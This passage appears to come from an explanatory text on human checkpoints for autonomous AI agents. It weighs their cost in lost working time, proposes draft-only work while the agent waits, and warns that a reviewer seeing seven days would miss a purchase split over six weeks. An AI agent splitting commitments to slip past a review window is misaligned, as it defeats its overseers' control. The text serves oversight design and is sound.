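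Checkpoints are most disruptive for users who want an agent to work unattended. If the agent stops at six every evening and the reviewer arrives at eight the next morning, it loses 14 of every 24 hours, or 58% of its working time. A weekly one-hour review takes up only 0.6% if the reviewer is ready when the agent stops. The firm can reduce the lost time further by letting the agent compare catalogues and draft emails while it waits, but not send anything. As with checks by a second model, the firm can also reserve checkpoints for commitments that are hard to undo.

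A reviewer who sees only the past seven days would still miss a purchase split over six weeks. Each review should therefore include a short history of the whole job, written by someone other than the agent.
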